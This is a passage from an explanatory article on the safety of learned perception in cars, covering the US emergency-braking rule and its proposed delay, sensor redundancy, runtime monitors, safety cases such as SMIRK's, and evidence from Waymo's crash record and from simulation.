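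Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard soon after it appeared. The agency responded in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024). It clarified the rules for warning sounds and displays and corrected an error in the test where a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. It rejected the carmakers' other requests, so the main performance requirements stayed the same.

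UN Regulation 152, which many other countries use, is less strict. Its 2020 text permits a car initially travelling at 60 km/h to crash at 35 km/h. That crash has about a third of the energy of one at full speed, so the rule greatly reduces harm without requiring the car to prevent the collision. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car can meet the UN limit by starting to brake 18 metres away, but it would have to start 28 metres away to avoid contact. Braking later lets the car base its decision on better evidence, but it also allows more low-speed crashes.

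### The proposed delay

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for the US standard from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, CollisionWeek reports. Manufacturers that build few cars would have until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA considers comments and issues a final rule, although some news reports, including Land Line's, describe the extension as already decided. The agency is also seeking comments on technical changes, according to a Reuters report on Boursorama, so the final rule could change the requirements as well as the date.

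NHTSA bases the proposal on preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles, in which AEB performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency fears that some would be unable to certify theirs by 2029 and so could not sell them.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, sued to block the standard in January 2025. It says the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology and considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. The court put the case on hold a month later while the government reviewed the standard. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, welcomed the proposed delay but also wants substantial changes. He warned that cars built to the current standard would drive erratically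 and confuse their owners, and that manufacturers might withdraw some models from sale. Safety groups call the delay unnecessary.

The crash records support part of NHTSA's case. AEB is already less effective in the dark, and its overall effectiveness rose by only about six percentage points between the oldest and newest vehicles PARTS studied. But the records also suggest that a demanding test is worthwhile. NHTSA's safety-rating programme includes a test in which a car at 45 mph approaches another travelling at 20 mph. PARTS found that AEB prevented fewer crashes in models that failed this test than in AEB-equipped vehicles in general. A stricter standard would also have the most room to improve AEB's performance in darkness and at high speed, so poor results in those conditions are a reason to keep the requirement as well as to allow more time for it.

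Bozzella's warning about erratic driving is harder to assess. It has some basis in physics, because a car that brakes earlier must act on less certain predictions. But better sensors and models can offset this, and complaint counts from today's cars do not show how often cars built to the new standard would brake unnecessarily. Measurements from prototypes would be much stronger evidence, and carmakers are in the best position to supply them.

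NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Each figure is only about 1% of US road deaths or injuries in 2023, even though AEB halves one common type of crash. The main reason is that most new cars already have AEB, so the standard would mostly improve existing systems. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit AEB to nearly all their US vehicles by 2022, and by the end of 2023 each had reached at least 95%. NHTSA put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion.

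These estimates also give a rough idea of the effect of a delay. Once every car on the road meets the standard, the deaths and injuries prevented in one year are about equal to those that one model year's cars prevent over their lifetime. Two more model years of cars below the standard would then mean about 720 additional deaths and 48,000 additional injuries, spread over the decade or more that those cars stay in use. Both numbers would be lower if many manufacturers met the standard early. If the 2029 deadline forced models off the market, as Bozzella and NHTSA fear, some buyers would keep older cars for longer, which would also lead to more deaths.

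## Limiting the harm a wrong prediction can do

Better sensors and more training make wrong predictions rarer, but some will still reach the software that controls the brakes. Engineers add safeguards to limit the damage, such as a second sensor, a simple program that can overrule the learned model, an alarm for unfamiliar images, or extra distance to the car ahead. These safeguards also need information about the road, which can be wrong too.

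### Sensors that fail together

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one object in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects something. If their misses are independent, both miss one object in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes both sensors fail, such as heavy rain, both miss about one object in 10,000. The pair then misses a tenth as many objects as a single sensor would, but 100 times as many as it would if the misses were independent.

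Almost all the remaining joint misses come from the shared cause. If engineers eliminated every miss with a different cause in both sensors, the joint miss rate would fall by less than 1%. A third sensor that fails in the same rain would help just as little.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception Simplex* that running several copies of a system protects against random faults but not against a mistake in the algorithm, because every copy has the same mistake. They favour systems that do the same job in different ways, as satellite positioning and motion sensors do in navigation. A camera and a lidar also work in different ways, although fog weakens both.

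The rule for combining the sensors also affects how often the car makes mistakes. If each sensor alone would cause a false braking every 2.8 hours, a car that brakes when either sensor detects something will brake falsely about every 1.4 hours. Requiring both sensors to agree removes most of these false alarms, but the car then misses an object whenever either sensor does, which happens with almost two objects in 1,000. A majority vote among three sensors reduces both kinds of error when the sensors fail independently, but it doesn't remove errors they share.

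### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

A runtime monitor is a separate system that checks a model during use and can override it. Many monitors follow the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for control systems. A complex controller, which may be a learned model, normally operates the machine, and a simpler controller that engineers can verify mathematically serves as a backup. A switch transfers control to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. A car approaching an obstacle must make this switch while it still has enough distance to stop.

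Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, combined a neural network with a set of rules to control a simulated car turning left across oncoming traffic. The network controlled the accelerator. The rules used the positions and speeds of both cars to check for a collision where their paths crossed, and braked if one was otherwise inevitable. Training penalised the network whenever the rules intervened, so that it would learn to drive without triggering them.

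The rules took the other car's position and speed as given. In a real car, these come from the detector and tracker. If the detector misses the oncoming car, the network and the rules both treat the road as clear, and the monitor does nothing.

Perception Simplex avoids this weakness by giving the monitor its own way of finding obstacles. The monitor uses lidar and an older geometric algorithm that looks for places where a surface rises sharply from the road. It compares the obstacles it finds with those the learned detector found. If the detector has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the monitor applies the brakes.

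The monitor does not need to identify the obstacle, so changing labels cannot disrupt it as they disrupted Uber's software in Tempe. But the guarantee Bansal and colleagues proved covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered the pedestrian in that crash.

The guarantee also holds only up to a certain speed, because the lidar can detect a low obstacle reliably only when it is close. For an obstacle 75 centimetres tall, the simulated car's limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which implies reliable detection from about 21 metres. That limit assumes a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of only 0.01 seconds, although the detection algorithm alone took 0.04 seconds on a small onboard computer. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit would fall to 56 km/h.

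Bad weather lowers the speed limit further. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. Their formula then gives a limit of about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog. The car has to detect the haze or fog before it can apply the lower limit.

The researchers tested the algorithm on lidar recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. Judging by eye, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into several boxes, so they counted no real misses. This is encouraging, but judgements made by eye can be wrong, and the same obstacle can appear in many successive frames, so the test contained far fewer than 7,565 independent cases.

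#### The cost of stopping too often

A cautious monitor can stop a car when it is safe to continue. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, placed an obstacle in the lane beside a simulated car and made the learned model miss it. The car could pass safely, and without a monitor it completed the route in all ten runs. With the Perception Simplex monitor, it completed the route in only one. The monitor had no information about lanes, so it stopped the car for an obstacle outside the car's path.

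The researchers then gave the monitor the learned model's estimate of where the lanes were. The car now usually just eased off the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane, and it completed seven of the ten runs. The researchers ended each run as soon as the car stopped, so the results do not show whether it could have set off again. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time with the learned model alone and never with either version of the monitor.

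Using the lane estimate lets the learned model influence the check meant to catch its mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* proves that the guarantee holds if the lane estimate is correct. It treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both tasks use the same sensor data and, in the car tested, the same end-to-end model. Glare could make the model miss a stopped car and misplace the lane markings at the same time. The monitor's lidar would still detect the stopped car, but if the monitor placed that car in the next lane, it would ease off the accelerator when it needed to brake.

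The monitor can also send the missed obstacle's position to the planner and request a new path, braking only if the new path is unsafe. In a separate simulation with an obstacle in the car's lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. It worked when the planner changed lanes before the car got close enough for the monitor to brake. The end-to-end model in the main experiment could not accept such a request.

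### Detecting unfamiliar input

A novelty detector checks whether a new image resembles the model's training data. It usually compares the numbers a neural network computes from the image with those from familiar images and raises an alarm if they differ enough. The National Academies recommend a novelty detector for every learned component.

These detectors can fail because a network learns only the features that its training task requires. For example, a network trained to distinguish cars from lorries might rely on size and outline and ignore which way up the vehicle is. An overturned lorry could then produce nearly the same numbers as an upright one, so the detector would not raise an alarm. More varied training data helps, but nobody can guarantee it includes every kind of difference the car will encounter.

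Researchers often compare novelty detectors at a setting that accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure how many unfamiliar images the detectors also accept. A car could not use that setting without further filtering, because at 30 images a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images would cause an average of 1.5 false alarms a second.

Even at a less sensitive setting, most of the detector's alarms can be false, as with emergency braking. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector flags 0.1% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and that one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. It would still raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds, and only about 6% of its alarms would be correct, so emergency braking would be the wrong response to them.

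A gentler response can work even when most alarms are false. The National Academies suggest that if a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and approach until the object is easier to recognise. At night, it could also turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and might move, the car should keep well away from it.

Some systems don't act on unfamiliar input. SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians, rejects unfamiliar detections before they can trigger the brakes. This prevents some false braking, but it could also prevent the car from braking for a real person in an unusual costume.

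Engineers can estimate a novelty detector's error rate by leaving some kinds of object, such as motorcycles, out of the training data and testing whether the detector flags them. The National Academies point out that the estimate applies to future surprises only if the omitted objects are representative of them, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

A related safeguard checks whether the car is still within the conditions it was designed for. If those are motorways in good daylight, the check could use satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to measure the light and detect fog or rain. If the check uses a learned model, engineers train it on examples from just outside the permitted conditions as well as inside them, but it will also make mistakes. Checking the road is easier than checking for fog, because a map shows whether the road is a motorway, whereas the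 system has to estimate whether the fog is too thick from an image that the fog has degraded.

### How much distance to leave

A car that keeps enough distance has time to react even if its prediction of what the car ahead will do is wrong. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule gives the minimum distance for following another car:

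*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

The rear car travels at *v*₁ and the front car at *v*₂. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at *b*₂, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car takes *t* seconds to respond and accelerates at *a* in the meantime. It then brakes at *b*₁, the least braking it is guaranteed to apply.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car starts braking at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for the 0.5 seconds it takes to respond, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres before it stops. The rear car therefore has to stay at least 40.4 metres behind.

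The result changes considerably if one of the assumptions is wrong.

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 40 m |
| The front car is travelling at 18 m/s, not 20 | 45 m |
| The response takes 1 second, not 0.5 | 57 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 59 m |

The formula guarantees safety only if the car measures the distance correctly. If the camera's estimate is 42 metres but the true distance is 38, the software calculates that the car is far enough away and does nothing. In the worst case, the rear car then hits the stopped car ahead at about 16 km/h.

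If engineers can limit the error, they can add the largest possible error to the required distance. In their lidar test, Bansal and colleagues allowed the algorithm to overestimate a distance by up to 5% plus 10 centimetres. With that limit, the car would need a measured distance of 42.5 metres to guarantee a real distance of at least 40.4 metres. It would also need to allow for errors in the front car's measured speed. But added distance doesn't help if the detector misses the front car, because the software then has no distance to check.

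*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reports simulations that show how much the formula depends on perception. A simulated car followed another vehicle along a lane and used RSS to decide when to brake, in 54 combinations of road, weather and steering method. All 54 runs were safe when the simulator supplied exact positions. When learned models estimated the positions from camera images, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45 runs.

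The 45 failures in 54 runs do not represent a normal failure rate, because the researchers chose severe conditions for those 45 runs, while the nine safe runs were all in clear weather. Keeping the RSS distance also does not prevent a car from leaving its lane. Still, the controller was the same in both sets of runs, so the errors in perception caused the failures.

### Controlling a car with imperfect measurements

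Engineers can design the controller to account for likely measurement errors. They often start with a perception error model, which replaces the camera and neural network with a simple formula in which the measured value is the true value plus a random error. Engineers can then test a controller in thousands of simulated drives without generating images, and they can sometimes prove limits on its behaviour.

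The car-following controller from Yan and colleagues uses a model of this kind, with random noise and periods when the detector loses the car ahead. When the detector is working, the controller responds to errors in both distance and speed. During a miss, it responds only to the difference in speed between the two cars, and more strongly than usual.

In the easier simulations, the detector lost the car ahead for an average of a quarter of a second at a time, and about 11% of the time overall. The new controller and the three existing designs used for comparison all handled these gaps. In the hardest simulation, the detector lost the car about 43% of the time, and the speed of the car ahead kept changing. The new controller continued to follow the car, but the other three failed, with collisions after about four and seven seconds.

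The comparison probably favours the new controller, because its designers knew how often misses would start and how long they would last. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these rates vary with weather, traffic and light, but leave out bias, such as a detector that consistently overestimates distance.

Two other assumptions may not hold for a real camera. In the model, the controller still receives the other car's relative speed during a miss, though with more noise. A radar might supply this, but a camera that has lost the car cannot measure its speed. Long misses are also extremely rare in the model. If misses last a quarter of a second on average, only 1.8% last longer than one second and about one in 160,000 lasts longer than three seconds. On a real road, low sun or spray from a lorry can easily hide a car for three seconds.

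#### Planning for the largest error

A control barrier function is a way to keep a car within safe limits at every moment. It assigns each situation a number *h*, which is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may choose any action that satisfies

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a car that starts safe stays safe.

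For example, let *h* be the distance to the car ahead minus the distance the rear car travels in two seconds. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and are 46 metres apart, *h* is 6 metres. With *α* = 0.5 per second, *h* may fall by up to 3 metres per second. Accelerating at 1 m/s² makes *h* fall by 2 metres per second, so the rear car may accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s².

A measurement-robust control barrier function applies the same rule but allows for the largest possible measurement error, so the car becomes more cautious as its measurements get worse. If the measured distance could be 4 metres too long, *h* might be only 2 metres, and the acceleration limit falls to 0.5 m/s². If it could be 8 metres too long, *h* might already be negative, and the car has to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. The guarantee holds only if the error has a firm limit, which engineers usually can't establish for a camera model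 in every kind of weather.

Miao and colleagues tried to learn the range of possible errors from data. They collected 5,000 pairs of estimated and true positions in 20 kinds of simulated weather. They then trained a Bayesian neural network, which produces a range of answers instead of one, to list the possible true positions for each estimate. The controller acted on the riskiest position in the list, such as the one closest to the car ahead.

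This correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe. On average, the car took only 2.8% longer to finish than it did with exact positions, so the improvement did not come just from driving slowly. In the other 12 runs, the true position was sometimes outside the list. In separate test data, the list contained the true position 91.2% of the time, but the proof of safety requires it to do so every time. At ten estimates a second, the car acts on a list that omits the true position almost once a second. Most of these errors are probably harmless, since a single bad estimate rarely causes a crash.

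The failures also depended on the steering method. Nine of the 12 happened with one method and none with another, although all the methods used the same correction. A better list of possible errors may therefore solve only part of the problem.

Acting on the riskiest position makes more sense for braking than for steering. The proof assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest position is safe in all the others. This is true of braking, since braking hard enough for a car 22 metres ahead is also enough for one 35 metres ahead. It is not true of steering when a car might be close to either the left or the right edge of its lane, because steering away from one edge could take it over the other.

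### When the fallback causes harm

Most of these safeguards end with the vehicle braking, stopping or moving out of traffic, which can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

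Cruise explained the fault in a recall filing the following month. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so it tried to move the car out of traffic when the car should have stayed still. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how the software responds after a crash.

Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy hired to reconstruct the crash, found that the software had stopped tracking the woman just before the car hit her. One of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not identify or track them as part of a person. The engineers concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and checked before driving on.

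Pulling over is often sensible after a minor crash, because a stationary car blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it. But it requires more information than staying still does, including whether anyone is under the car. As at a stopped school bus, waiting does far less harm than hitting someone, so the car should move only when it is almost certain that nobody is in danger. Software that has just lost track of a pedestrian in front of the car does not have enough evidence to justify moving.

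Staying still is not always safe either, for example on a railway crossing. A remote assistant could check the camera images before the car moves, but this takes time, and the assistant can also be wrong, as happened when a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin.

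## Evidence needed before a learned model controls brakes

Even with safeguards, a carmaker has to show that the whole system is safe enough before selling it. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence such as test results supports each claim. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, the experimental pedestrian-braking system.

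SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. The simulated car drives on rural single-lane roads at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight and without other traffic. It meets at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, a learned detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second learned model checks whether the image resembles its training data. It compresses the part of the image around the object into 1,024 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. This works badly for unfamiliar images, so SMIRK rejects the detection if the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original. If the detection also passes some common-sense rules, such as that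 pedestrians must be on the ground, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

### From a safety goal to a number

SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Its developers identified two hazards that could be fatal. The system could miss a pedestrian, although the driver might still brake, or it could brake falsely, which they assumed the driver would have no chance to counteract. They therefore required the detector to find pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds, and the system to reject objects unlike those in its training data.

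The developers then turned these requirements into numerical targets, such as missing a pedestrian in at most 7% of images taken within 50 metres. They adapted the targets from earlier research, including a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York guide to safety cases for machine learning. They did not derive them from an estimate of how many people the system might injure. Meeting the targets therefore shows that the model performs as specified, but does not show that the targets are strict enough.

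The simulator had eight pedestrians. The developers used three for training, two for tests during development, and three for the final test: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Simple shapes such as cubes and pyramids represented everything that was not a pedestrian. Engineers who had not helped develop the model led the final test, which used 208,884 images.

| Target | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
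|---|---|---|
| Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false positives per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made twice as many false positives as the target allowed. The check brought them within the target, but it also rejected many real pedestrians, which increased misses about 18-fold. Borg and colleagues concluded that the complete system met every requirement. But they compared the result for the five-image sequences with a limit of 3%, and the system failed their written requirement, which allows only 1%.

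The averages also hide two larger problems: the detector often mistakes other shapes for pedestrians, and SMIRK depends heavily on the check to reject them. The published counts imply that only about 700 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres came from scenes with a shape instead of a person. The detector mistook the shape for a pedestrian in about 300 of them, or 43%, although the check rejected every shape. The reported rate is only 0.21% because nearly all the other images came from scenes with a pedestrian. On a real road, where a radar detects far more signposts and bins than people, a detector this poor at telling objects from people would cause many more false alarms.

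The second problem is that more than 90% of the additional misses involved the construction worker, probably because he looked unlike the three people in the training images. With the check on, SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. Another requirement was that a pedestrian's appearance should not affect detection.

The developers also tested the whole system in 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian. It braked every time, including four times for the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before hitting the pedestrian. In the other, it hit the pedestrian at almost its original speed of 16 m/s (58 km/h). Both drives counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start braking.

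The simulated pedestrians never stopped or changed direction, so the drives could not reveal one likely cause of false braking. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes four seconds before a predicted collision is still 56 metres away, and many real pedestrians would stop or change direction in that time.

### What the standards cover

Four documents guide this kind of work for road vehicles, and each covers a different part of the problem.

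| Document | Main question | Example for pedestrian braking |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if a part malfunctions? | A computer fault freezes the camera image |
| ISO 21448 | Can the system cause harm without a malfunction? | The detector misses a person in low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Are the learned model and its data good enough for their safety role? | The training images include too few children |
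| UL 4600 | Does the evidence support the whole safety argument? | A claim about night driving relies on daytime tests |

ISO 26262 was written for conventional electronics and software. Engineers who follow it list the hazards a malfunction could cause and apply stricter development rules to the more serious ones. A detector can miss a construction worker without malfunctioning, because its program may be running exactly as its developers built it.

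ISO 21448 covers such cases. Engineers test the situations they know the system handles badly and search for others. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking away. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so it does not cover stop signs that someone has altered to fool a detector.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies these ideas to artificial intelligence in vehicles, including how developers choose data, test a model and monitor it in use. It was still in preparation when Borg and colleagues wrote their safety case, and ISO published it in December 2024. UL 4600, which is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires the developer to write a safety case for the whole vehicle, covering design decisions, risks and tests, and keep it up to date.

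None of the four documents sets a limit on how often a learned detector may miss a pedestrian. The National Academies define safety as keeping risk below a tolerable level, which engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to agree on. A developer can follow all four documents and still choose a safety target that others consider too weak.

### What current methods leave open

The National Academies conclude that learned components do not currently meet the standards for safety-critical systems. Training them to reduce their average error makes them less accurate in rare situations, and no current method guarantees consistent performance across all the conditions a vehicle will operate in.

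One difficulty is specifying what the model should do. Engineers can specify a brake controller as a relationship between requested and measured deceleration, but nobody can write a formula for all the images that contain a pedestrian. The training and test examples serve as the specification instead, and they are always incomplete. Developers can mathematically prove some narrow properties, such as that small changes to an image's pixels will not change the label. These proof methods do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing.

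The National Academies recommend setting separate accuracy targets for different situations, with stricter ones where an error would do more harm. A separate team should decide which test data to collect. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, those requirements are more likely to be sound. Developers should also change the background of test images to check whether a model relies on irrelevant cues. SMIRK's developers followed some of this advice by using an independent test team and reporting results for groups such as children. But they didn't set a separate target for the construction worker, so his result was only counted as part of the average.

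### How many miles are enough

Driving on real roads tests a system against situations its developers did not choose. Suppose failures happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

3/*n*

Under this "rule of three", a small test can prove little. SMIRK completed 26 simulated drives towards simple shapes without braking falsely. Even if the drives had been a random sample of real encounters, they would only rule out a false-braking rate above about 11%.

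In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

The required distance depends on the human record used for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the distance to 224 million miles. A national rate also includes motorways and rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for robotaxis on city streets.

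A good system could easily fail this test. If its fatality rate were half of 1.09 per 100 million miles, it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to reach the same confidence. Researchers therefore learn more quickly from injuries and other crashes, which are far more common.

### Waymo's crash record

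The latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's own researchers published it in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They calculated human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data, and divided the crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly.

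An earlier comparison by Waymo researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. Minor crashes are hard to compare because people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. Until June 2025, by contrast, companies had to tell federal regulators about almost any contact involving an automated car.

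IIHS, the insurer-funded institute where Cicchino studied automatic braking, tried to solve this problem in a study that has not yet completed peer review. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had been an ordinary one, and answered yes or maybe for 22%.

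Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes and covered about 50 million miles in the study period, according to Carrier Management (2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68%. Because there were only 64 crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

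The judgements were subjective, but only large errors would reverse the result. Waymo's cars would have had 203 such crashes at the human rate, so the researchers would need to have wrongly excluded 139, more than twice as many as they counted.

The result varied more between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that the sample there was small. The human figures cover whole urban areas, including suburbs, and all times of day. If Waymo's cars drove more in busy central streets, the comparison may understate their advantage there.

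Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Cars that often braked hard for no reason would probably be hit from behind more often, so the lower rate is some evidence against frequent, dangerous false braking. It does not rule out false braking on empty roads or where following drivers have time to react.

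Waymo has since published figures for more than 270 million miles in five cities, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The 95% reduction means about three such crashes, compared with the roughly 57 implied by the benchmark. Even allowing for chance, this is strong evidence of an improvement if the benchmark is right. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and its mileage would meet Kalra and Paddock's test only if nobody had died and the system had stayed the same throughout.

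Many of the human-driven cars in such comparisons are old. Waymo's work with the reinsurer Swiss Re included a study of liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which also compared the robotaxis with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars. Older equipment in the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference in claims. But liability claims mainly measure crashes for which someone blames the insured driver or company, so they don't measure total risk.

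All these comparisons have limits. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the IIHS study counts only collisions and omits cars that block emergency vehicles or pass stopped school buses. A dangerous fault can therefore persist without affecting the crash rate. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's data come only from urban roads that the company had already mapped. They provide little evidence about other roads, and even less about other companies' cars.

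Researchers cannot calculate a comparable rate for most other companies, because the United States does not require companies to publish the mileage of their automated cars and these companies release little or none. Teoh and colleagues therefore studied only Waymo's. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so even this independent study relied on the company for one of the two numbers used to calculate the rate.

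### After a software update

Waymo's record combines many versions of its software, and the next version may behave differently. A change to one part can cause a fault elsewhere, as happened with the update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses.

Restarting the mileage count after every update would make some evidence impossible to collect. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to just over 270 million six months later, or nearly four million a week. At that pace, one software version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo releases updates much more often than that.

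Common outcomes provide evidence faster than rare ones. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have between two and three injury crashes a week and would have about 15 at the human rate. If an update made the cars as dangerous overall as human drivers, the company would probably notice within a week or two. A fault that appears only around school buses could go unnoticed for much longer, so engineers have to search the driving records for encounters with them.

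Old evidence still has some value when most of the system is unchanged. If engineers count each mile with the old software as a tenth of a mile with the new, 270 million old miles count as 27 million new ones. The fraction is hard to justify because a small change in the code can have large effects on the road. Insurers have a similar problem when a fleet moves to a new area, and can give the local record more weight as it grows. Engineers could do the same in a safety case after an update, but until new evidence accumulates, the result depends mostly on how similar they believe the two versions to be.

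Updates can also use up test data. If SMIRK's developers added the construction worker to the training images, the system would probably recognise him more reliably, but they could no longer use him to test how well it recognises people it has never encountered. They would need a new pedestrian, and they had already used all eight in the simulator's catalogue.

Freezing the software would avoid these problems but leave known faults in place. The National Academies consider continual updates necessary for vehicles on open roads because new kinds of objects and situations keep appearing. Engineers should collect examples of these, retrain the model, adjust how the vehicle responds and test it again. Each update therefore needs its own evidence, much of which must come from tests engineers can repeat quickly.

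### What simulation can replace

Simulation is most useful for situations that are too dangerous or rare to stage repeatedly on a road. Engineers can simulate a child running into a car's path thousands of times, changing the speed, light or parked vehicles each time. After updating the model, they can repeat every test that an earlier version failed.

Simulations can also estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated test drives with the route-planning software from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. Although the simulator supplied the exact positions of all road users and the state of the traffic lights, the software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as the average human driver.

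This result points to serious problems in the planner, the simulated traffic or both. The test bypassed perception, so the result does not include harm from a camera missing a pedestrian. Engineers would have to compare the simulator with real driving to find out how much of the crash rate comes from unrealistic traffic.

A simulator with cameras and radar can also test perception, but the test is only as realistic as the simulated world. In SMIRK's simulator, almost nothing varied between scenes except the clouds and the objects the developers added. The developers gave all pedestrians the same radar reflection and all shapes a different one. A real radar might receive a much weaker reflection from a child than from an adult, and these tests could not show whether that would make SMIRK brake too late.

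More simulated miles do not solve this problem. By the rule of three, 275 million miles without a simulated death would put an upper limit on the death rate only in the simulator. To apply that limit to real roads, engineers need evidence that the simulator reproduces real dangers and how often they occur. They can recreate recorded drives and check whether the detector makes the same errors on simulated images as on real ones. They can also brake a real car on a test track and compare its stopping distance with the simulated one. Engineers can use these comparisons to decide which simulated results to trust, but not to check situations that nobody has recorded.

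## Insulin pumps and aircraft

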